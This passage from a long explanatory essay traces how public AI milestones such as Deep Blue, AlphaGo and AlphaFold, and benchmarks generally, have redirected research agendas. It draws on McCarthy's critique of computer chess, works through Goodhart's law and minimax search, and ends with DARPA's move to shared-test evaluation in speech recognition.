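# How public AI milestones, from chess to mathematics, have redirected research

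## What a milestone demonstration is and how it can steer research

A milestone demonstration is a public feat that a laboratory or its sponsor presents as proof of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), and chooses partly because people outside the field will recognise it. In the best-known early example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Laboratories have since sought similar feats in the board game Go, in predicting the shapes of proteins and in competition mathematics. The researchers usually have a broader aim, such as building a machine that can learn whatever a person can. Historians, computer scientists and the laboratories themselves disagree about whether the feats advance that aim or replace it.

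### Demonstrations, benchmarks and proxies

A benchmark is a fixed test with a score, which researchers use to compare systems over time. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a dataset and a metric that a research community has adopted as its shared way of comparing methods. One example is ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. A program guesses what each photograph shows, and its score depends on how often it is right. Any group can run such a test at any time and compare the result with earlier ones. Deep Blue's match, by contrast, was a single public event with a winner. Raji and colleagues distinguish the two, confining their criticism to tests built on datasets and saying little about "gameplay demos".

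Roboticists made a similar distinction when they founded RoboCup, a football competition for robots. *RoboCup*, by Kitano, Asada and colleagues, uses "landmark project" for a goal with wide appeal that would be a major achievement but have little direct social or economic benefit, and "standard problem" for a common task on which researchers can evaluate their theories and algorithms. Robot football was meant to be both. Kitano and colleagues thought chess had worked well as a standard problem because a program's rating showed exactly how strong it was. The same activity can therefore serve as a benchmark for decades and also provide a demonstration at a single event.

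A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, and demonstrations and benchmarks can both serve as one. In June 2016 OpenAI (2016), then six months old, wrote that a metric for intelligence was tricky to define but that it needed one "to measure our progress and focus our research". It wanted the metric to direct its work as well as record it. OpenAI planned to test a single program on a collection of games, robot tasks and language tasks, and to use the combined result as its measure of intelligence.

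Benchmarks for language models have a poor record on construct validity, which is how well a test represents the ability people claim it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review of 445 such benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all.

### What the founders said they wanted

In this report, an original goal is the purpose a field or laboratory stated before it took up a milestone. For the field as a whole, the natural source is *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). In it, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation in August 1955 for $13,500 towards a two-month summer study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a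 machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They listed seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and creativity, but no contests.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, published in 1950. Yet his personal research plan of 1955 placed chess among the most advanced human activities, alongside proving theorems and writing music, and he proposed to begin with simple environments and work up "through a series of easy stages". John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth, planned to design an artificial language suited to conjecture, and hoped that a machine using it could learn to play games well and do other tasks. In both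 plans, skill at games would come from understanding something more basic. McCarthy and colleagues also recognized that a machine able to check whether an answer is valid could try all the answers in order. They called this method inefficient and wanted a theory of efficient calculation to rule it out.

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, had an equally broad aim. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, co-founder Hassabis (2024) described it as a laboratory founded in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that would match or exceed people at intellectual tasks generally. He was recalling this 14 years later, but earlier evidence agrees. According to Hodson's magazine profile, *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis first showed the company's name in public at an August 2010 talk titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building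 AGI". In 2015 International Business Times quoted his summary of the aim, to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else".

Games were the "proving ground" in this plan. The company had its goal before its Go project, but its founder, Hassabis, had wanted to win at Go before the company existed. Hodson reports that in 1997, soon after Deep Blue's win and 13 years before the company was founded, Hassabis spoke of one day building a program to beat the best human Go player.

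OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit that would advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without having to earn a financial return. In the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The phrase on OpenAI's site now ends "as possible", without "safely". The laboratory should be held to the earlier wording, which made safety a limit on how widely to share AI.

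OpenAI's founders were already wary of milestones. They recalled that people had once expected solving chess to lead to human-level intelligence, but the solution, a search over a huge number of moves, was much less general than hoped. By the following summer they had nonetheless picked several recognisable targets of their own, including a household robot and a single program that could play many games. In *Special projects*, Sutskever, Amodei and Altman (2016) added a program to win online programming competitions. OpenAI said it meant to develop general learning algorithms by pursuing these targets. This is a bet on carry-over, the use of a milestone's methods on other problems.

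When OpenAI later created a new legal structure to raise more capital, Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, restated the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They also quoted the Dartmouth conjecture as the field's founding vision. Neither they, nor Hassabis, nor the Dartmouth group explained in these statements how to tell whether the goal was getting closer, so researchers were bound to use some proxy for progress.

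### Four routes from a feat to a research agenda

A feat can change what researchers work on by way of public attention, money, people and methods.

The first effect of a milestone demonstration tends to be public attention. Chess gave computer scientists an audience that had existed before computers. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) begins the story with the Mechanical Turk of 1770, a chess-playing "automaton" with a man hidden inside, which toured for 84 years. Few problems in the Dartmouth proposal could have drawn a crowd. Hodson puts the audience for DeepMind's 2016 Go match at 280 million.

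A milestone can bring in money if the people who control budgets are in that audience or answer to it. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, so it depended on the goodwill of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hodson describes favourable publicity as a source of leverage over Alphabet, and the careful unveiling of results as a way of "managing up". Most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously, and the profile does not trace any budget decision to a particular feat, so this is better evidence of how insiders saw the arrangement than of what DeepMind gained from publicity. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) draws on studies of auditing to argue that organisations rely on formal indicators because outsiders can read them and managers can defend them. A won match has both properties. The sums involved can also be small. Ensmenger recounts that in 1965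 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on correspondence chess, and did so by calling chess the fruit fly of AI.

Researchers move when a feat makes a topic look promising or an employer look attractive. Kitano and colleagues set out to use this effect with a "publicly appealing, but formidable challenge" to revitalise AI research, and they added a league for simulated players so that a wider range of researchers could join. Crediting a milestone with such moves requires checking the dates. DeepMind already had more than 100 research scientists in 2015, a year before its Go match, so the match cannot explain why they came. Employees whom Hodson interviewed credited the research programme and its freedom from academic pressures.

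A technique spreads when it wins and others copy it, and which technique wins depends heavily on the task. Chess favours a program that looks many moves ahead, because the players take turns, both see the whole board, and nothing changes while a player thinks. In robot football, the scene changes constantly and each player sees only part of it. Ensmenger compares the choice of task with the choice of a laboratory animal. Geneticists took up the fruit fly because it was easy to keep, and research on inheritance flourished while embryology was neglected.

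A successful method also influences which problems researchers choose next. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis listed three features that make a problem suitable for AI: an enormous space of possible combinations to search, a clear objective to optimise against, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go and protein structure prediction easily meet all three criteria. Deciding which scientific questions are worth asking has no clear objective, so a laboratory that selects problems by these criteria will tend not to work on it.

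### Displacement and added effort

Showing that other work suffered when a laboratory put people on a milestone is much harder than showing that it put them there. Effort that moves to the milestone from other work is displaced, while effort that would not otherwise have existed is added. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, none of them working on a contest, and wants a contest team of 20. It can move 20 of its researchers, which displaces effort, or hire 20 more people, which adds it.

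| | Other work | Contest | Total | Other work as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Moves 20 people | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| Hires 20 people | 100 | 20 | 120 | 83% |

The shares in the last column are nearly the same, even though other work lost a fifth of its people in one case and none in the other. So we can't tell from a complaint that the contest "takes up a sixth of the laboratory" whether it has displaced other work.

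Evidence that a milestone displaced other research would be an absolute decline in that research, shown by named researchers who changed projects, teams that closed, fewer papers on the older topics, or less compute (the processing power for training and running AI systems) for everyone else. Evidence that it added effort would be growth in total research while work on other topics held steady, preferably with a sponsor on record as funding only the contest.

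Two problems remain even with good records. The 20 new hires may have left university posts, in which case the laboratory grew without adding any researchers to the field. The laboratory might also have hired 20 people anyway and put them on other work. That work would then have had 120 people instead of 100, a loss that no headcount would show.

Public statements by laboratories rarely include the data needed to test whether a milestone redirected research. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) wrote that beyond "the moments that capture widespread imagination" DeepMind ran a broad programme of fundamental research, with hundreds of papers a year. This is evidence against the idea that contests had taken over the company. But Hassabis did not say how staff were divided or give figures for an earlier year, so his statement doesn't show whether the programme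 was larger or smaller than it would have been without the contests.

### Goodhart's law

The standard explanation of how a proxy goes wrong comes from economics. In the 1970s, central banks in several countries began targeting measures of money because those measures had moved together with inflation. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that in most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart drew the general lesson in 1975, and its popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* traces that wording to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on auditing in British universities.

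A number may track something valuable closely as long as nobody is trying to raise the number. Once money or reputation depends on it, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may bypass the valuable thing. People took strong chess play as a sign of general intelligence because every strong player they had met was a thinking human. A computer can play as well by brute-force search, examining a very large number of possible move sequences with little knowledge of the game, so its strength is much weaker evidence of intelligence.

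The law does not hold everywhere with equal force. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, and in particular on how often that discrepancy is extreme. The intuition is simple enough:

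measure = goal + discrepancy

The highest scores come from cases with a high value on the goal, a large discrepancy between the score and the goal, or both. The top scorers are mostly good when huge discrepancies almost never occur, but if these occur even occasionally, they account for many of the top scores, and selecting more strictly yields more of them.

The distinction roughly applies to the laboratory of 100. Suppose nobody learns anything from winning the contest. The original goal is no worse off if the team's 20 people were added to the laboratory, but the contest has set that goal back if they were taken from work that was making progress.

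Some researchers think the worry is overdone. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues that scoring models on how well they predict brain activity has not corrupted that field in practice. Simple tricks did not produce a perfect match, the largest gains came from real advances in AI, and researchers commonly check several metrics at once. The paper also raises the objection that all the metrics in use might be picking up the same irrelevant features. Organisers can also change the target regularly. RoboCup's *Objective* describes annual rule changes intended to bring the games closer to real-world conditions and to avoid artificial set-ups that only improve performance in the league.

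### The feats in order

RoboCup gives the date for Deep Blue, and Hassabis's own accounts give those for DeepMind's feats up to 2020.

- 1954: IBM and Georgetown University demonstrate machine translation from Russian into English.
- 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess.
- 2005: Driverless vehicles complete a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.
- 2011: IBM's Watson wins the television quiz *Jeopardy!*
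- 2012: A neural network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2013: DeepMind's DQN program learns to play Atari video games.
- 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go, four games to one.
- 2018: DeepMind's AlphaFold wins CASP, a contest in protein structure prediction held every two years since 1994.
- 2019: DeepMind publishes its work on mastering the video game StarCraft II.
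- 2020: AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures at CASP to within the width of an atom.
- 2024: Google DeepMind's systems reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- 2025: Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad.
- 2026: AI systems prove famous open conjectures in mathematics.

### Three views of what the feats do

One view is that the contest replaces the research goal. Ensmenger argues that the techniques best suited to winning at chess drew researchers away from more general and more fruitful work. Another view is that shared tests are how a field advances, because common data and a common score let researchers see which methods work, and steady small gains add up even when breakthroughs are rare. A third view is that demonstrations serve their sponsors. Kitano and colleagues, who use the Apollo moon landings as their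 model of a successful landmark project, concede that the landings were meant to win national prestige and show technical superiority over the Soviet Union.

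## The view that the contest replaces the goal: chess

John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, thought chess was a good research subject but that tournaments had spoiled it. *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), his review of a book on computer chess, appeared in *Science* less than four weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In it he wrote that the field's "fixation" on success in tournaments "has come at scientific cost".

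McCarthy complained that computer chess taught researchers less than it should have. Ensmenger, a historian of computing, argues that chess also drew AI as a whole away from more fruitful work. The evidence for McCarthy's claim is considerably better.

### What Shannon, Turing and Simon hoped to learn

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance. He hoped that solving it would act as a "wedge" into more significant problems, and he listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including machines for routing telephone calls, translating languages, making logical deductions and orchestrating a melody.

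Shannon thought chess was the ideal place to start because its rules and goal are sharply defined, it is moderately difficult, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. He also noted that people generally believe skilful play requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that thinking can be mechanised or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

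Alan Turing wrote a chess program on paper before any machine could run it. In *Chess* (1953), he called it "a caricature of my own play" because he had based it on introspection about how he chose his moves. He published the record of a game the program lost to a weak player. He also suggested that a program could learn by varying the values it gave to the pieces and keeping those that produced the best results.

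Turing did not treat winning at chess as the test of intelligence. *The Play's the Thing*, a 2026 conference paper on early British game programs, quotes him as saying that it was "quite easy" to write a program that could win. He thought intelligence involved departing from that kind of disciplined computation.

Herbert Simon, who worked on both computing and psychology, had the most ambitious hopes for computer chess. He and his colleague Allen Newell argued in 1958 that a chess program had to make good moves for the right reasons, and that the work was valuable as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". According to Ensmenger, Simon believed that anyone who built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual activity. That would follow only if a machine had to play the way people do to play well.

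### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning on a small tree

A program that followed every line of play to the end of the game would never make a mistake. Shannon showed why this is impossible in practice. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A program must therefore stop after a few moves and estimate which side is ahead.

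Shannon's estimate, called an evaluation function, gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each of several pawn weaknesses and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The program subtracts Black's total from White's, so a positive score favours White.

Minimax is the rule for choosing a move from these estimates. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. After Black's best reply, White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. The scores in this table are made up, but they produce those three values.

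| White's move | Black's first reply | Second reply | Third reply | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +9 | +2 | −7 |
| C | 0 | −6 | +3 | −6 |

Black wants a low score and will choose the lowest number in whichever row White picks. White should therefore pick the row whose lowest number is highest, which is A. Move B could lead to White's best position, at +9, but only if Black blunders. In a deeper tree, the program starts from the final positions and works backwards, taking the minimum on Black's turns and the maximum on White's.

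Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer by evaluating fewer positions. Suppose the program has examined all of row A and found that White can secure +1. It then evaluates Black's first reply to B and finds −7. Black can now hold White to −7 or worse after B, so the other two replies cannot make B better than A, and the program skips them. The first reply to C scores 0, which is also below +1, so the program skips the rest of that row. It has evaluated five positions instead of nine.

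The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program tries B first, then C and then A, it has to evaluate all nine positions. With 30 moves for each side, there are 900 positions after one move each. A program that happens to try the best moves first needs to evaluate only 59 of them, 30 for the replies to the first move it tries and one for a reply to each of the other 29. Newell, Simon and Clifford Shaw added the technique to their chess program in 1958. Several others, including McCarthy, seem to have invented it independently.

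Alpha-beta always chooses the same move as minimax. Forward pruning is riskier, because the program discards moves that look unpromising without examining their consequences. Shannon called a program type A if it examined every move to a fixed depth, and type B if it followed selected lines further and stopped only when the position was quiet. The dispute was over whether to search every move or only the promising ones. Ensmenger calls the winning approach "minimax", but type B programs also use minimax, on a smaller tree.

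Shannon expected type A to be slow and weak. Even a machine that examined a million positions a second would need more than 16 minutes to look three moves ahead for each side. He contrasted this with a chess master who considered 44 positions before choosing a move in an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. Shannon still thought a computer should rely more on "brutal calculation" than a person does, with a little selection to limit the number of positions. So when type A won, it refuted his forecast about efficiency more than any theory he held about the mind.

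### Why searching every move won

According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective (type B) programs were more popular until the 1970s, when faster processors and better algorithms made type A stronger. McCarthy dated the end of forward pruning to about 1969. Ensmenger emphasizes the early 1970s, when Chess 4.0 won the American computer chess championship and other programmers almost completely abandoned type B.

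Chess programmers had a good reason to switch away from selective search. As McCarthy himself acknowledged, the early selective programs sometimes threw away good moves, and with only about 40 moves in a position, a computer could check them all.

Full-width search was also easy to program. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program, Microchess, into 1,024 bytes of memory, and versions of it for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies. A programmer needed little knowledge of chess to get started, and thousands of amateurs took up chess programming. They could rewrite the evaluation function without changing the rest of the program.

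A faster computer made the same chess program stronger without any new ideas. Ensmenger writes that performance rose linearly with processing power, which can't be right if performance means how many moves ahead the program searches. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) estimated that each additional ply, a move by one player, multiplied Deep Blue's work by four or five. At that rate, a computer twice as fast searches only about half a ply further. But chess programmers gained that half ply every time hardware speed doubled, and nobody working on planning or language could count on a similar gain.

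Before computers arrived, chess players had also built most of what an experimental science needs. They had a notation for recording games, a large literature on openings and endings, regular tournaments and, by the 1960s, the Elo system of numerical ratings. With these, a programmer could show that a program was stronger than it had been the year before. Such evidence was especially valuable in the 1970s, when the critical Lighthill Report in Britain led to cuts in AI funding. Ensmenger observes that researchers in language processing and automated deduction had no comparable successes to point to.

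### What the contests rewarded

Eight years before the Deep Blue match, McCarthy argued in a draft, *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (June 1989), that sport and commerce had overshadowed research in computer chess. Computer chess was an exciting sport, and chess machines were a small but profitable product. The tournament calendar encouraged people to plan one to three years ahead. Scientific papers were not the main output of either sport or commerce, and competitors in both had reasons to keep their improvements obscure.

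Some chess programmers agreed. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu et al., 1991) records a conference panel in Sydney at which Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta called most current work on chess programs "engineering, not science". Speed and playing strength were so closely linked that making the part of a program that lists legal moves 10% faster would reliably improve its play, while writing a program that could learn was a long project that might not. After more than 30 years, Schaeffer said, nobody understood how errors arose from the interaction of search and chess knowledge, and nobody was building tools for describing that knowledge to a program.

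Publicity and prizes also encouraged researchers to focus on winning. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the weakness of chess programs. AI researchers responded by arranging a game between him and MIT's program MacHack, and he lost. Researchers widely used the result to deflect his broader criticism of AI, though it had no bearing on that criticism. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Ensmenger says that the prize accelerated a "narrow focus on building machines that could defeat people". A program could win it by any method, even if nobody learned anything from how it played.

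In the 1970s McCarthy persuaded a DARPA programme manager that a student's thesis, which used chess positions to study pattern recognition, was scientifically worthwhile. The manager still asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support. McCarthy concluded that funders regarded chess as frivolous unless they wanted it for publicity.

This anecdote comes from one person, and there were exceptions. McCarthy thought that two strong programs of the 1980s, Hitech and Deep Thought, had escaped attack partly because they demonstrated special-purpose hardware, which was then in fashion. Lawson reported in *The Pentagon Plays Chess* (1989) that the US military was interested in Deep Thought for the arms race. Neither exception involved money for studying how people or machines reason about chess.

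### Racing fruit flies

In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy named three features of human play that he believed programs would need for problems harder than chess. Early chess programs used two of them, but later ones replaced both with more computing.

The first was forward pruning. Chess programs could do without it, but a position in Go can offer up to 361 moves, too many to search in full. The second was reasoning by analogy. An early Soviet program rejected a move if it had already found a similar move to be bad in a similar position, unless something relevant had changed. By 1997, McCarthy wrote, programs spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. Tony Marsland, also of the University of Alberta, had told the 1991 panel that nobody had significantly improved the analogy method in 15 years, or even tried simple forms of it in serious programs.

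The third feature was partitioning. A person looks at the king's side and the queen's side somewhat separately and then considers how they interact, whereas chess programs treat the board as a whole. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play almost as well as on a normal board, but a program built on the principles of the time would face too many moves to search deeply.

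McCarthy summed up his objection with Kronrod's comparison of chess to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly. If geneticists had concentrated from 1910 on breeding flies for racing, he wrote, there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

McCarthy thought the fly was an excellent laboratory animal and objected only to the racing. Ensmenger uses the same comparison but draws on the historian Robert Kohler to argue that even a careful choice of animal shapes a science. Working with the fly favoured research on inheritance over embryology, the study of how an organism develops. Geneticists also turned the variable wild insect into a standard one suited to mapping chromosomes. In Ensmenger's account, AI researchers likewise changed what playing chess meant.

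Interest in *Drosophila* stagnated once chromosome mapping had become routine. It revived when geneticists brought wild varieties of the fly into the laboratory, began working outside the laboratory themselves, and used the fly to study whole populations. Ensmenger finds no such revival in computer chess, so his comparison is harsher on chess than on the fly. Genetics neglected a field because of its choice but gained fundamental theory, while in his judgement AI gained very little theory from chess.

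### Deep Blue and its defenders

The 1997 match had a prize fund of $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner. Deep Blue ran on 30 processors with 480 custom chess chips and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. It won by 3½ points to 2½. IBM then dismantled the machine. It had played six games in that form, too few for an Elo rating. Ensmenger says its workings "have never been revealed to the satisfaction of the research community", but three members of the team published a technical description in 2002.

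Seirawan and colleagues noted that IBM avoided speaking of AI when it discussed the result and talked instead about the RS/6000 SP, a parallel computer it was selling. This fits McCarthy's suspicion that a large company would find it easier to justify chess as publicity than as research. By McCarthy's account, IBM had done pioneering work in AI between 1956 and 1959, then dropped the subject until 1983, partly because an executive feared that the public would find it threatening. He added that a historian could probably correct some of the details.

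Critics quickly argued that Deep Blue had shown no intelligence at all because it searched blindly. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who had told his students only a year earlier that a win like Deep Blue's was many years away, largely shared their conclusion but thought their argument was bad (*How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, 1997). He considered Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow that it could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. Blind search did not settle the question, he argued, because any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as, presumably, the firing of a single neuron.

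McDermott's example was a grandmaster who compares the current position with 10,000 remembered ones. People call this insight because the right memory simply comes to mind. If a computer made the same comparisons, everyone could see the labor involved and would call them blind. He also defended the slow route to better chess, saying that AI advanced through many small improvements and that "solid but unglamorous results" were more satisfying to live on.

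This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that search cannot be part of intelligence, but it doesn't answer McCarthy. He complained that chess programmers had stopped studying methods that harder problems would require, and a solid result in chess can still be of little use for those problems.

In a reply written with Toshinori Munakata, Simon argued that Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov, after its loss in 1996, owed more to chess knowledge than to speed. IBM had doubled the machine's speed between the matches, which extended its search by only a fraction of a ply, yet grandmasters saw a marked change in how it played. Simon and Munakata credited a large library of openings, better evaluations and, most of all, an ability to recognise types of position and weigh their features differently. For instance, the machine might value a bishop more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

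Simon and Munakata inferred much of this from the games and from comments by IBM's team, but the arithmetic about speed is persuasive evidence that "brute force" is an incomplete description of Deep Blue. Their account also suggests how far the aim had moved since 1958. Simon now described a machine whose strategy was "not meant to imitate a human", and whose knowledge came partly from a grandmaster IBM had hired as a consultant. He and Munakata recommended that programs learn such patterns for themselves, which is close to what Turing had proposed more than 40 years earlier.

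Despite his criticism, Schaeffer credited chess research with several lessons for AI. It had shown how far simple search could go. It had also produced iterative deepening, in which a program searches one level deep, then two, then three. This technique is useful in other search problems too. Finally, chess research had shown that the standard AI languages and ways of representing knowledge were too slow for competitive play.

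The first of these lessons was less obvious before the match than it seems now. In 1989 McCarthy thought it plausible that known techniques and faster hardware would beat the world champion within ten years. In 1991 Schaeffer predicted that conventional methods would fall short for a long time, even on a machine 1,000 times faster. The match settled this disagreement, though McCarthy learned little from it that he had not expected.

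### How much of AI was chess?

Ensmenger writes that chess "dominates AI" the way the fruit fly dominates the history of genetics. His evidence is hundreds of academic papers, thousands of programs and millions of games, and the prominence of chess in textbooks and on their covers. He doesn't say how many AI researchers worked on chess or what share of the field's papers and money went to it. Hundreds of papers over about 50 years is an average of at most 20 a year.

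By the end of the 1980s, people working in the field described computer chess as a much smaller area of research. Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) wrote that it had fallen from a prominent application of AI to "a peripheral area". Frey (1991), who defended chess research as excellent empirical science, said that most of the AI community saw it as a "misguided child". David Wilkins of SRI International, a research institute in California, told the 1991 panel that it was significant how many results chess had produced "considering the lack of funding". McCarthy recalled computer scientists urging him to leave the "backwater" of chess for something practical.

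Computer chess was peripheral and poorly funded in the 1980s, so it cannot have taken much away from the rest of AI. It could more plausibly have done so in the 1970s, since Frey says that chess had once been central, as do Donskoy and Schaeffer. Even then, other AI researchers continued to work on knowledge-based programs. McCarthy (1989) briefly discussed one of these, MYCIN, in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, a talk to a Canadian computing conference. MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections from a store of medical rules. He criticised its lack of common sense but agreed that such programs had become a useful technology. Much of the effort in chess also came from hobbyists, who would probably not have been doing AI research otherwise.

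Displacement within computer chess is far better documented. Robert Levinson, who chaired the 1991 panel, said that full-width search had been so successful "that little else has been tried". The panel's summary gave this success as one reason AI researchers had lost interest, since there seemed little reason to work on anything else if brute force worked. This evidence suggests that tournaments deprived AI of a good test subject more than they drew people away from the field. Researchers who wanted to study planning or learning went elsewhere, and those who stayed in chess had little reason to study either.

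### Would the neglected work have succeeded?

McCarthy's 1989 talk includes an example that is awkward for his argument. In 1974 Hans Berliner, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, published a chess position to show that programs needed an overall strategy. White wins by walking the king around a chain of pawns and capturing one from behind. Berliner argued that a program looking five plies ahead would miss this plan and make an aimless king move. On the morning of the talk, McCarthy asked several competitors at the world computer chess championship, in the same city, to try the position on their programs. All the programs solved it by brute force in 3 to 20 seconds.

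McCarthy was unmoved, because people solve the problem much more simply. A player sees that the black king must stay near a dangerous white pawn and that its exact moves otherwise don't matter. If the white king started further away, so that the plan took 14 moves instead of 10, a person would find the problem no harder, while a searching program would have to look further ahead. McCarthy was right about the difference between the two methods, but the position was no longer evidence that programs needed the human method to win.

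Attempts to put human knowledge into programs had mostly been disappointing. Levinson said this was because applying the knowledge took too much computing. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought and later worked on Deep Blue, reported that several rounds of changes by strong players had not significantly improved Deep Thought's evaluation function and had sometimes made it worse. The experts were adding their prejudices along with their expertise. Hsu preferred to tell the program which features mattered, such as isolated pawns, and use statistics from recorded games to set most of the weights.

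Learning was the more promising of the neglected methods, and the best evidence from the period comes from backgammon. *AI Game-Playing Techniques* (Nau, 1999) summarised a 1998 panel on whether game research was useful for anything else. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, had used backgammon to develop learning algorithms that inspired other researchers' work on scheduling for the space shuttle, controlling lifts and assigning channels to mobile phones. Schaeffer's draughts program, Chinook, had led to methods of storing and retrieving data that were starting to be used in DNA sequencing.

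Most of the 1998 panellists thought games had been a useful testing ground, but several of the more useful ideas had little to do with minimax. Early work on alpha-beta had helped lay the foundations for theories of search, but later work on tiny gains in its efficiency had little application outside games. David Fotland, who wrote a Go program, pointed out that search was the smallest part of most game programs. Most of the work went into knowledge about one game, which was no use for anything else.

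DeepMind's AlphaZero eventually achieved stronger chess through selective search and learning, but it used hardware far more powerful than any available in the 1970s. More work on learning in that decade might have brought such methods forward by some years, but it probably would not have produced a champion by 1997. There is no evidence in the historical record that more work on hand-written chess knowledge would have brought similar progress.

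### McCarthy's better contests

McCarthy wanted to keep the competitions but change them. In 1989 he proposed that the International Computer Chess Association supplement its ordinary tournaments with events in which judges would choose critical positions and set questions about them. Contestants could also bring their own positions, and the program that found the right answers while examining the fewest positions would win. In 1997 he suggested that tournaments severely limit computation, for example by allowing one second per move on a single model of personal computer. He believed that champion-level play was possible with enormously less computing than Deep Blue used, and that the limits would direct attention to scientific advances.

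The 1997 version would have stopped competitors from winning by buying a bigger machine. But it would still have rewarded the 10% improvements that Schaeffer complained about, since on identical computers the program with the fastest code examines the most positions, and full-width search already ran well on very small machines. Counting positions, as McCarthy had suggested in 1989, would have avoided this problem because faster code would have given no advantage. But a program could do a huge amount of calculation on each position and still have a low count, so organisers would have had to limit both the number of positions and the calculation spent on each.

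Wilkins, who credited Barney Pell with many of the ideas, described a more radical contest to the 1991 panel. It would use a chessboard and chess pieces, but the organisers would wait until the match began to announce how the pieces moved and captured and what counted as winning. The programs would then play a long series of games under time limits. They would have to work out what was worth aiming for, because their programmers could not have tuned an evaluation function to the game in advance.

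## The view that shared public tests are how a field advances: speech and image recognition

In the contest Wilkins described, programs would have had to play a game their programmers had never seen. American speech researchers had been competing on similar terms since 1987. DARPA gave every team the same recordings to learn from, then scored their programs on new ones. This is the common task method, which organises a field around shared data, a shared score and open competition.

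Defenders of shared public tests credit them with most of the achievements of machine learning, the building of programs that learn from examples. In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) quotes the statistician David Donoho, who concluded in 2017 that machine learning has succeeded essentially in those fields that used such tests systematically.

### Why DARPA wanted a score

DARPA had spent decades funding AI without a reliable way to tell whether the work was good. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a sociological history of the field, describes annual grants of two or three million dollars to leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with few conditions. In the 1980s some programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the projects they funded, and the researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. The managers judged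 the work partly by the speakers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

Funding for speech recognition was especially hard to win. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive who had written a pessimistic report on machine translation in 1966, attacked speech research in a letter to a scientific journal. He compared its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. His more useful complaint was that engineers built elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything, so that the work was "an experience, not an experiment". Apart from one programme in the early 1970s, American funders largely avoided speech recognition until the mid-1980s.

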